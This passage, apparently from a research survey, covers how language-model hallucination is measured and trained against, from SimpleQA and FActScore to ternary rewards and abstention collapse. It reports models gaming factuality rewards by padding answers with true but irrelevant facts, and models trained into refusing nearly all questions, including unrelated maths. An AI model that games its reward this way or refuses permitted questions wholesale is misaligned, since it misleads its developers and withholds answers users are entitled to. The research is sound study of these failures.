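Those results are now outdated, and the test largely is too. Bang and colleagues reported in 2025 that *TruthfulQA* had entered training data. They also found more than 200 questions on which the usual multiple-choice scoring marked Llama-3.1-405B wrong when it may have been right. According to one reference answer, recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country. Thailand decriminalized cannabis after the benchmark came out and later reversed that policy, so the reference answer was false for a time.

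OpenAI's SimpleQA avoids most of the disagreement between the real world and a dated source by asking only about facts that should never change. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had people write 4,326 questions, each with a single answer. For example, a writer could not ask who Meredith's partner is in *Grey's Anatomy*, but could ask who it is in Season 13. A second person had to reach the same answer independently, and at least one of four OpenAI models had to get the question wrong.

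An automatic grader marks each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong, and almost never declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. Anyone who ranks these models must decide how many correct answers are worth giving up to avoid a wrong one.

Even questions this narrow sometimes have faulty labels. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% were defective, often because respectable sources disagreed, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities and removed near-duplicates like these. They also dropped another 145 questions that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources.

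Haas and colleagues also found answers that were hard to grade. One question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify in an hour. The reference answer is 200, and a model answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. They replaced exact numbers with acceptable ranges, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4 although the model had not changed.

A model that can search the web can answer nearly all SimpleQA questions correctly. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% for GPT-5 with reasoning and search, which is close to the ceiling if 3% of the labels are wrong. The benchmark remains useful mainly for testing what a model knows without search. Wei and colleagues left open whether models that are accurate on short questions are also accurate in long answers.

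### Long answers cut into claims

Min and colleagues found that claims appearing later in a model-written biography were less likely to be correct, perhaps because models begin with common facts such as nationality and profession, and perhaps because early mistakes lead to others. A test with one-line answers cannot detect this decline.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. The score is a simple proportion:

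*FActScore = number of atomic facts the source supports / number of atomic facts in the answer*

They average this over the prompts that the model answers. The measure assumes that people can agree on whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia meet these conditions reasonably well, but political commentary would not.

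ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 facts each and scored 58.3% in 2023. The score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored only 71.5%. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences contained both supported and unsupported facts, so Min and colleagues did not grade whole sentences.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that a model can raise this score by refusing to write about obscure people or by stating fewer facts. In their study, annotators marked irrelevant facts separately, and these lowered the score just as unsupported facts did, even when they were true. Automated versions of the score often don't check relevance, and models have learned during training to exploit this by adding true but irrelevant facts.

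### How automated checking goes wrong

Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so researchers now use language models for most of it. These detectors extract claims, use a search engine to find evidence, and then judge each claim. Entailment detectors also extract and judge claims, but they don't have to search for the evidence.

Extracting claims from a text can introduce errors. Bang and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that the Japanese Empress's flag has a similar chrysanthemum design but is smaller, and has a white background and a square shape. Their three extracted claims cover the chrysanthemum, the background and the shape but omit the size comparison, so no later step could catch a mistake in it. Extraction can also remove context that a claim needs. If a program defines a function and then calls it, a detector that searches for the call alone finds nothing and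 reports the function as invented.

A search can miss evidence. SAFE, a common detector, runs five searches per claim but receives only the snippets on Google's results page. If the supporting passage is in a table or footnote, SAFE marks a true claim as unsupported. An ambiguous snippet can also make a false claim look correct. Human annotators miss evidence too. Min and colleagues reexamined 30 of PerplexityAI's "unsupported" claims and judged that 10% of the labels were mistakes. One mislabeled claim was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, a fact that appears on Wikipedia's page about the newspaper but not on its page about Arbore.

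The reference also depends on where a detector searches. A detector would reject the Tokyo answer if it searched today's web but accept it if it searched only an old copy of Wikipedia. This is why Bang and colleagues do not use web search to check long answers.

The final verdict is a model's judgment. Fan and colleagues had two graduate students check about 120 claims against academic papers. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the claims. Fan and colleagues' judge, which reads full documents, matched the students' consensus on 87.9%, and SAFE matched it on 81.8%.

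### Requiring the model to cite its sources

Fan and colleagues built *HALLUHARD* to make claims easier to check. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A language model then generates two follow-up questions in the role of the user. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

In the first three domains, the judge extracts claims together with their citations. It searches up to five times, opens web pages and PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages. It then checks whether the cited work exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. In programming, the judge checks the whole answer for invented packages, imports and functions.

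Fan and colleagues give an example of a citation that passes the first check and fails the second. A model cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that its questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it requires answers that do not change over time.

Web search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning from 53.8% to 38.2%. Both were among the leading models when the benchmark appeared in February 2026. Search did not lower GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases, which was 33.5% without it and 35.6% with it.

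On research questions, search nearly eliminated invented references but often left the claims unsupported.

| Model | Bad reference | Bad reference, with search | Unsupported content | Unsupported content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Hallucination rates outside programming tended to rise as the conversation went on, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later.

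Fan and colleagues define hallucination as a lack of grounding, so a true claim with the wrong citation fails, and these figures are not rates of factual error. They argue that the citation is evidence of what the model is drawing on, which avoids the need to search its training data. A bad reference is still a serious fault for a lawyer who intends to cite the case. But a developer who used this test as a reward would be training the model to cite well, which can have drawbacks. *Copying Is Not Grounding* cites a 2023 finding by Nelson Liu and colleagues that, in AI search tools, more precise citations come with more copying from the sources and lower perceived usefulness.

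### Training on the share of true claims

The first methods for training models against factual errors used the *FActScore* idea to build preference pairs. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) describes how to do this without human labels. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and a program splits them into claims and scores each claim for truthfulness. In each pair, the answer with the higher average score is preferred. The scores come from either reference texts or the model's own confidence in each claim. When they come from the model's confidence, the training target is no longer strictly factual error, because a model can be confident in a false claim.

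A preferred answer may still contain false claims, and ordinary preference training makes those claims more likely too. *Mask-DPO* (2025) ranks answers by their share of correct sentences, then trains the model only on the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect sentences in the worse one.

Preference training can also make answers less useful. *FLAME* (2024) reports that the 2023 approach made models more factual but worse at following instructions. Training for instruction following encourages long, detailed answers, but a model trained for factuality can most easily avoid false claims by writing less. Training on preference pairs for both goals worked better than training on pairs for either one alone.

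*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) tried to keep answers from getting shorter by pairing only those whose lengths differed by less than 10%. Llama-3.1-8B's share of supported claims rose from 45.0% to 67.8% after fine-tuning and preference training. However, GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time.

### An all-or-nothing reward

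In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a binary retrieval-augmented reward instead of one based on the share of claims that are true. For each training prompt, they saved up to ten web pages from a Google search. During training, a retriever selects the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with them. The answer earns 0 if anything in it contradicts the passages, and 1 otherwise.

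A page of correct history with one wrong date therefore scores 0. "I don't know" scores 1, and so does a claim that the passages neither confirm nor contradict, such as the one about Kang Ji-hwan's donations. This scoring closely matches Liu and colleagues' formal definition, which also excludes unknown claims.

Chen, Asai and colleagues compared this with a graded reward that uses VeriScore, which measures how many of an answer's claims the evidence supports. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. PopQA tests knowledge of little-known facts, GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to judge the quality of open-ended answers.

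| Measure | Original | Graded reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Incorrect answers on PopQA | 71.2% | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Incorrect answers on GPQA | 50.0% | 41.1% | 28.3% |
| AlpacaEval score | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten general benchmarks | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

The evaluation of long answers was stricter than the reward because it also counted unsupported claims as incorrect. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing false claims with uncheckable ones. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

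Before training, the model rarely declined to answer short questions. Afterwards, it declined 55.2% of those in PopQA and 27.5% of those in GPQA. On PopQA, the figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20% of all questions to 18%. If the model had declined the same number at random, correct answers would have fallen to about 10%, so it mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When Chen, Asai and colleagues told it to guess, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, which suggests that it had not lost knowledge.

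The model kept its general skills in mathematics, programming and following instructions, and its average score on the ten benchmarks rose slightly. This is partly by design, because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of these benchmarks fell by more than 10%. They tested only two models, the larger with eight billion parameters.

They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the passages do not contradict. Like the binary reward, this reward does not penalize claims that the passages neither support nor contradict, but it gives partial credit. The model exploited it by adding true statements of little relevance. Under the binary reward, extra true statements do not raise the score, and each one risks a contradiction.

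### Loss of detail and how to prevent it

Suppose a user asks for a biography of a minor politician. One answer makes five safe claims, such as her nationality and profession, and all are true. Another makes twenty useful claims about her career, two of which are false. The share of true claims is 5/5 = 1 for the first answer and 18/20 = 0.9 for the second. A reward equal to this share is higher for the first answer, although the second contains more than three times as many true claims.

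The binary reward favors the short answer even more strongly, by 1 to 0. If the model removes the two errors, the long answer also earns 1, the same as the five safe claims or "I don't know". A penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the detail in place. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made this penalty too weak, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded detail directly. If *F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the total number, their reward is:

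*R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)*

The first term is roughly the share of true claims, the second rewards detail, and the third is meant to keep the answer relevant and useful. With λ = 0.1 and a natural logarithm, the first two terms add up to 1.01 for the five safe claims and 1.15 for the twenty claims with two errors, so the longer answer scores higher. It also scores slightly higher on the first term alone, 0.86 to 0.83. The researchers added 1 to *T* only to avoid dividing by zero, but this also lowers the scores of short answers more than those of long ones.

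They trained Llama-3.1-8B with different parts of this reward. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Truth only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
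| Truth and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Truth and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding truth and detail without the judge gave the highest share of supported claims but the least popular answers, because the model had learned to add general facts that were true but irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the judge mostly fixed this, but the problem returned when the weight on detail was high. For their main model, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues set λ to zero, which removed the reward for detail.

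Adding a judge for relevance may not stop a model from padding its answers with true claims that don't address the prompt. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran several training methods and examined a reward that combines a score for supported claims with one for relevance. The relevance score had little effect on the total, so a true claim that did not address the prompt earned as much as one that did. For every method that produces long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such filler. Another reward the paper tested was supposed to check claims against Wikipedia, but it looked pages up by title, and ordinary questions don't come with one.

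Counting true claims cannot distinguish useful detail from filler, so some newer methods specify in advance what a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) prepares a checklist of facts for each question, and adds a reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) measures how much of a weighted list of requirements the answer covers, and its precision, the share of its content that is both correct and necessary. The reward is the weighted harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

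Suppose the list for the politician's biography has twenty equally important points, and each true claim in the example covers one of them. The five safe claims have a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25, for a combined score of 0.4 if both count equally. The twenty claims with two errors score 0.9 on both, and 0.9 overall. Adding facts about immigration law would reduce precision, because they are unnecessary in this biography. The weakness of this approach is that a person or model has to write a good list for every training question, and the reward treats a true and interesting fact as unnecessary if the list's author did not think of it.

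## Hallucination as confidence without support

A model shows unsupported confidence when it states something more firmly than its own grounds justify, so an evaluator cannot detect this just by checking the answer against a document or the world.

### Guesses, mistakes and lies

Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a retired teacher who appears nowhere in a model's training data, and the model replies "12 March". The answer has about one chance in 365 of being right. Under this definition, it is a hallucination even if the date is correct, because the model had no more reason to give that date than any other. The reply "I don't know, but if I had to guess, 12 March" would not be a hallucination, even if the date were wrong.

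Suppose that every reference work in the training data gives the same wrong birth year for a composer, and the model repeats it. The answer is a factual error, but the model's confidence is supported because it had good grounds for the answer. A model that learned to hedge here would also have to hedge on almost everything it had learned well.

Lying is different again, because a liar states something while believing the opposite. Like a hallucination, a lie goes beyond the speaker's grounds, but the liar could say what they believe instead, while a model that guesses a birthday could only say that it is uncertain.

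In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue that models are "in an important way indifferent to the truth of their outputs". They take "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who writes in a passage reprinted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* that bullshit need not be false but misrepresents what the speaker is up to. Hicks and colleagues are not confident that chatbots have intentions, but they distinguish two senses of the term and argue that models clearly meet at least one. Their view also implies that a lucky guess can be faulty. However, they apply the term to the overall activity of language models, so it cannot separate a model's guesses from its well-supported answers, as a developer would need to do to train against guessing.

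Liu and colleagues use the term "incentive errors" for cases in which a model may register its uncertainty but answers confidently because of its training. They exclude these errors from their definition of hallucination.

Nobody can directly inspect a model's grounds for an answer, so researchers usually measure how often it answers the question correctly or how much its answers vary across repeated attempts. Both measures are imperfect. A model that gives the same wrong birth year for a composer every time looks ignorant by the first measure but well informed by the second.

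### Facts that appear only once

The best-known account of why models guess is *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026). They define hallucinations as "confident, plausible falsehoods", which excludes guesses that happen to be correct. But their explanation also applies to these guesses, because the same pressures produce both correct and incorrect ones.

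They begin with a simpler task, which is to tell valid statements from errors. Half of the test items are valid statements drawn from the same source as the training data, and half are errors chosen at random. Any language model can take this test. A statement counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If *err_iiv* is the share of items the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and *err* is the share of errors in the text it generates, then:

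*err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ*

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ compares how often the model's own output and real text contain statements above the cutoff. The factor of 2 arises because each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, while a model that misclassifies it as valid generates it with a probability above 1/|E|. If the model gives valid statements too little probability, the remainder goes mostly to errors.

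Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A small δ means the model is calibrated in a special sense: its output matches the frequencies in its training text. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large.

Birthdays are nearly impossible to classify without having seen them, since nothing else about a person reveals the date. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen. Where *sr* is this share of facts seen once and *N* is the number of training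 examples, the following holds with at least 99% probability:

*err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ*

For birthdays, |E| is 364. With a billion examples, *sr* = 0.2 and δ = 0, the error rate is at least 18.9%. The bound holds even if the training data has no errors and contains plenty of "I don't know" answers. Country capitals appear many times in the data, so the bound sets no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

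The theorem assumes that facts are random and unrelated, and that the training examples resemble the questions users will ask. It does not explain why models have often made up references to books and articles, since real ones usually appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of such works. The theorem also does not show that a finished chatbot has to guess, because later training can teach it to abstain, though it then loses this kind of calibration.

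### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to teach models to abstain because developers choose models by their scores on tests that give no credit for abstaining. On such a test, an answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns 0. Some answer always has a chance above zero of being right, so abstaining is never the best choice.

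"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even that benchmark's grading instructions could rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of them.

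Kalai and colleagues then tested whether such grading would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. The model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. They ran the test in February 2026 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions, using four models that newer versions have since replaced. Each cell in the table gives the score without the safeguard and then with it. For the last column, the prompt stated how much credit abstaining would earn.

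| Model | Accuracy | Errors cost a point | Errors cost a point, with the scoring stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first two columns imply that GPT-5's wrong answers fell from 44% of the questions to 14%, but its correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so anyone judging the check by accuracy alone would reject it.

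### Stating the cost of a mistake

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which the question itself states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *L* points and abstaining earns 0. Answering is worthwhile if its average score is above zero:

*p − (1 − p) L > 0*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p* (1 + *L*) > *L*, and therefore:

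*p > L / (1 + L)*

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold. If a mistake loses 3 points, the threshold is 75%. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is 0 and the score is ordinary accuracy.

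A grader can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving credit *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) for abstaining and nothing for an error. With *L* = 3, abstaining earns 0.75, so answering gives a higher expected score only when confidence is above 75%. Kalai and colleagues used this wording in their main test because it is easier to understand.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, each scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so never answering would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were right. This is direct evidence of unsupported confidence, because the prompt had specified how sure the model should be before answering.

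Under open rubrics, every model's score improved even when errors carried no penalty. In that condition, however, the researchers replaced the check with an instruction to pick the better of the two answers, which makes the result less impressive. A better illustration is GPT-5-mini, which had scored below o4-mini on ordinary accuracy because it was more cautious. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, above o4-mini's 20.2%.

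Users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, and a mistake about an elevator's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym. Their three categories (correct, incorrect and abstaining) also omit hedged guesses such as "I would guess 12 March", which are often the best answers if hallucination is defined as unsupported confidence.

### Teaching facts or teaching "I don't know"

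A dataset for this definition must account for what a particular model knows. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this for PaLM 2-S, a long-obsolete Google model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers for each set. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown.

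One such question was "Where is Benedict located?" The dataset's answer is Hubbard County, but the model said Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington or Texas. A developer who wants to remove factual errors would fine-tune the model on "Hubbard County". That label is true, but training on it teaches this model to state something it has no grounds for.

Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data and tested the model on other questions. It learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on the test questions fell in a nearly straight line:

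*accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned / all examples)*

The damage extended to facts the model had known well. After brief training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered 95.6% of the test questions on which its most likely answer had always been right, but only 55.8% after it had learned the whole training set. Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. The model did better when trained on facts it had sometimes got right than when trained only on the facts it knew best.

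These results support the common conjecture that fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to make things up. But the model had to answer every question, so the study measured wrong answers, and forgetting could explain some of them.

The R-Tuning method changes the label instead. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of it by sampling 256 answers to each training question and replacing the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was right. For Benedict, that label would be correct if hallucination is defined as unsupported confidence, but it would be wrong for another model that knew the county.

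Models trained this way often become too cautious. R-Tuning reduced Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to factual questions from 44.5% to 39.5% when it had no retrieved documents, but it also reduced correct answers from 40.1% to 25.8%. On school mathematics problems, which were not in the training data, correct answers fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model abstained on 91.3% of these problems, so it seems not to have learned reliably when to abstain.

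### Detecting guesses from disagreement

A detector for factual errors needs evidence about the world. A detector for guesses can look only at the model, which makes it useful for questions nobody has answered yet. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced the best-known method of this kind. It has four steps:

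1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks words.
2. Use an entailment model to group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Texas" and "It's in Texas" go together.
3. Estimate the probability *P* of each group, for example by its share of the answers.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ *P* ln *P*, which is high when the answers spread over many groups.

If ten answers all mean Texas, the semantic entropy is 0. If five mean Texas, three Louisiana and two New Mexico, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. If the answers were not grouped by meaning, ten ways of saying "Texas" would look like uncertainty. The developer picks a cutoff above which the system flags the answer or abstains. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, semantic entropy consistently detected errors better than measures based on the probabilities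 of individual tokens. The agreement check used by Kalai and colleagues is a crude version of the same idea that uses only two samples.

Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method, semantic entropy, detects "confabulations", errors that are arbitrary as well as incorrect. It misses any mistake the model makes consistently, such as the composer's wrong birth year. This is a serious gap in a detector of factual errors, but missing the birth year may be correct for a detector of unsupported confidence, because the model had good grounds for its answer.

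However, a model can answer consistently without good grounds. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model settle on one answer to a question. If that answer is a guess, the entropy of the model's answers falls even though it has learned nothing about the subject.

High entropy can be misleading too, since ten answers to "Name a city in France" may all be different and correct. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) distinguish this aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much the model knows, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

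Semantic entropy also does not measure how firmly the model states its answer. "Texas" and "possibly Texas, but I'm not sure" fall into the same group if the entailment model does not account for the hedge, though only the first overstates how much support the model has for its answer. A full detector would have to compare the spread of the answers with the confidence expressed in each one.

### Three rewards instead of two

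Wei, Yang and colleagues used a ternary reward to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. It gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Their binary reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know", whereas the binary reward from Chen, Asai and colleagues gave "I don't know" full marks.

The training used GRPO, which compares a group of answers to the same question. If a group consists of one wrong answer and one abstention, both score −1 under the binary reward, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. Under the ternary reward, the abstention scores higher and becomes more likely. If the group also contains enough correct answers, the abstention scores below the group's average and becomes less likely.

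The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's results on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The ternary reward halved the wrong answers compared with the binary reward, but correct answers fell by 3.7 percentage points. On the hardest questions, which almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the ternary reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained with the binary reward was wrong on nearly all. Unlike R-Tuning, the ternary training did not make the model cautious on unrelated tasks. On the school mathematics problems, it got 84.6% right and abstained on 2.7%.

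Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining and concluded that 0 works best. They judged this by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of correct ones, a measure that gives abstentions 0. If the measure gave half a point for each abstention, the model trained at +0.5 would come out ahead, by 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how harmful a mistake is, as the threshold formula implies. A ternary reward with equal gains and losses sets the threshold at 50% for questions about film trivia and drug doses alike.

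### Collapse into constant abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to the reward for abstaining can make a model stop answering altogether. They trained two small models on questions from medical entrance exams. IBM's Granite-3.3-2B chose "I don't know" on none of the test questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.5, on 7% at −0.25, on 78% at 0, and on all of them at 0.3. For Qwen3-4B, the share rose only from 0% to 41% over the same range. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the difference for Granite is far too large to be chance.

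Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced this "abstention trap" to the groups of responses that GRPO compares. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. Abstaining is the best response in these groups, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. Once the model abstains in every response to a question, all the responses earn the same reward and learning stops.

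Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* why the usual penalty for drifting from the original model fails to pull the trained model back toward answering. If *a* is the probability that the model answers, both the push from the reward and the pull from the penalty contain the factor *a* (1 − *a*), which falls from 0.25 at *a* = 0.5 to about 0.001 at *a* = 0.001. Both therefore fade as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, so the training curve looks like progress.

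According to Che and colleagues, this collapse happens only if answering every question would lose points on average. The results from Jha and colleagues are consistent with this. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite was right 46.8% of the time. That is above the 37.5% threshold implied by a reward of −0.25, but below the 50% and 65% thresholds implied by rewards of 0 and 0.3. With those two higher rewards, Granite stopped answering most or all questions. Qwen3-4B was right 67.5% of the time, above all three thresholds. In the CRAG test with retrieval, Llama started with more right answers than wrong ones, which may explain why it did not collapse.

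The collapse also requires the model to use shared parameters for hard and easy questions, so that training on the hard ones affects the easy ones. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of hard and easy questions and tracked 500 that it could answer. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer one of these fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A larger, seven-billion-parameter model also collapsed, then started answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

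GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty a developer sets for wrong answers, because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. If one of eight responses is an answer and the rest are abstentions, the adjusted reward for that answer is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. A penalty of 9 should set the confidence threshold for answering at 90%, but once answers become this rare, training moves the threshold toward 50%.

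### Proposed repairs

Gao and colleagues make the reward depend on whether the model can currently answer the question. If at least one response in the group is correct, correct answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is correct, abstaining earns +1. In an initial stage, they train on part of the data with no reward for abstaining, so that the model improves its answers first.

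On a set of real search queries, their model got 42.7% right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% for the model trained with the ternary reward. Which model is better depends on the penalty for wrong answers. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, their model scores higher, 26.0 to 23.4 per hundred questions. If three points are deducted for each wrong answer, the ternary model scores higher, 0.4 to −7.4.

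Their rule can also encourage guessing. Suppose a model answers a question correctly one time in ten. The chance that a group of eight answers includes at least one correct answer is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. In those groups, the reward would penalize "I don't know" as severely as a wrong answer, even though a model that is so rarely right has good reason to abstain.

In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model that searches for information over several steps. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the model should have refused only when its chance of success was below 5%, but it refused 99.9% of the time. Without that reward, it got 49.3% of the questions right. Refusing is much easier to learn than searching. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of successful searches before training it with rewards, it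 refused only 23.9% of the time, even with a reward of 0.2 for refusing.

Their repair sets a separate reward for each question, based on the model's earlier success rate *p* on it:

*reward for refusing = 1 − p^γ*

They call γ the "courage" factor, and they lower the reward if the model refuses too often across a batch of questions. Without that adjustment, γ sets a confidence threshold. Refusing and answering earn the same expected reward at *p* = 0.5 when γ = 1, and at about *p* = 0.25 when γ = 0.2, the setting that worked best. With γ = 0.2 and the preliminary fine-tuning, 66.2% of the answers the model gave were right, up from 55.9%, while its overall accuracy fell only from 55.2% to 52.9%.

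*TIAR*, by Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), keeps the ternary reward but adjusts the training signal for abstentions according to how many of the attempted answers in the group were right. In a single training run, it improved abstention decisions over the plain ternary reward on 17 of 31 datasets, which is too small an advantage to show that the adjustment reliably helps.

### Rewarding an accurate confidence report

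Che and colleagues propose a more thorough change. During training, the model answers every question and reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. The developer applies a confidence threshold only when the model is in use, so the same model can serve for film trivia and drug doses with a different threshold for each. Because the model cannot abstain during training, it cannot learn to abstain on every question.

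The model's reported confidence *c* is graded with the Brier score, written here as the reward 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This rewards accurate confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 0.7 loses 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on average, compared with 0.3 if it reports 1.

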